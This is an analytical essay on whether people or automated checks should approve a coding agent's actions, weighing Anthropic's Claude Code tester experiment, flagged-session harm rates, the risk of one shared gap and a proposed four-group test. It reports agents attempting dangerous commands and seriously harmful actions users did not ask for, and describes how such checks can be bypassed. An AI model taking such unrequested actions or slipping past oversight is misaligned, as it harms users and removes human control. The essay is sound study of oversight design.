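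### Should people still approve an agent's actions?

If people rarely catch a coding agent's dangerous actions, developers can replace most human approval with automated checks or redesign the approval process so that people catch more of them. Anthropic chose automated checks for Claude Code in August 2026. The main evidence for that choice is its experiment with paid testers, in which the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed.

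These figures also show that the testers would have added little as a second layer. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and would have kept all the interruptions. If the testers had refused the missed commands as often as the rest, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

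Automated checks might encourage people to give agents more work, which could increase the number of dangerous actions. According to Anthropic, business users who adopted the checks produced about 25% more pull requests. But at the rates in the experiment, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for more of them to get through the automated checks than through human approval.

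Anthropic also examined real sessions flagged by its safety systems. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to use and may have used the two for different tasks. The figures also depend on which sessions the systems flagged and on how an AI model graded the harm.

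One could object that the experiment tested a bad version of human review, because testers had to judge one command after another in projects they did not care about. Anthropic did not compare its automated check with a process in which people reviewed only a few important decisions, such as whether to accept a plan.

The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of recent sessions included at least one action that the check blocked. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't separate harmless actions from dangerous ones.

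If 1,000 companies use the same automated check, an attacker who finds a gap in it can exploit all of them, while 1,000 human reviewers are less likely to all make the same mistake. People who no longer review ordinary actions may also lose the skill to judge unusual ones. Practice requests with planted faults could slow this loss, but they would bring back some of the interruptions that automated checks removed.

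In practice, the two sides disagree less than the choice suggests. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when a change to a live system could do serious damage. Claude Code also goes back to asking for approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user has good reason to suspect something is wrong, so these requests should get more attention than routine ones. The recommendation to review important changes is less certain to work, because it relies on users to recognise those changes and remember to review them.

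A fair test would give the same programming tasks to four groups. The first would approve every command, the second would approve plans and a few irreversible actions, the third would rely on automated checks, and the fourth would combine automated checks with human approval of irreversible actions. The researchers would plant the same dangerous actions in each group's tasks and count how many dangerous and harmless actions people or software blocked. If the fourth group stopped clearly more dangerous actions than the third, the extra interruptions might be justified. Otherwise, developers would do better to have users spend their time deciding what the agent may access before it starts work.
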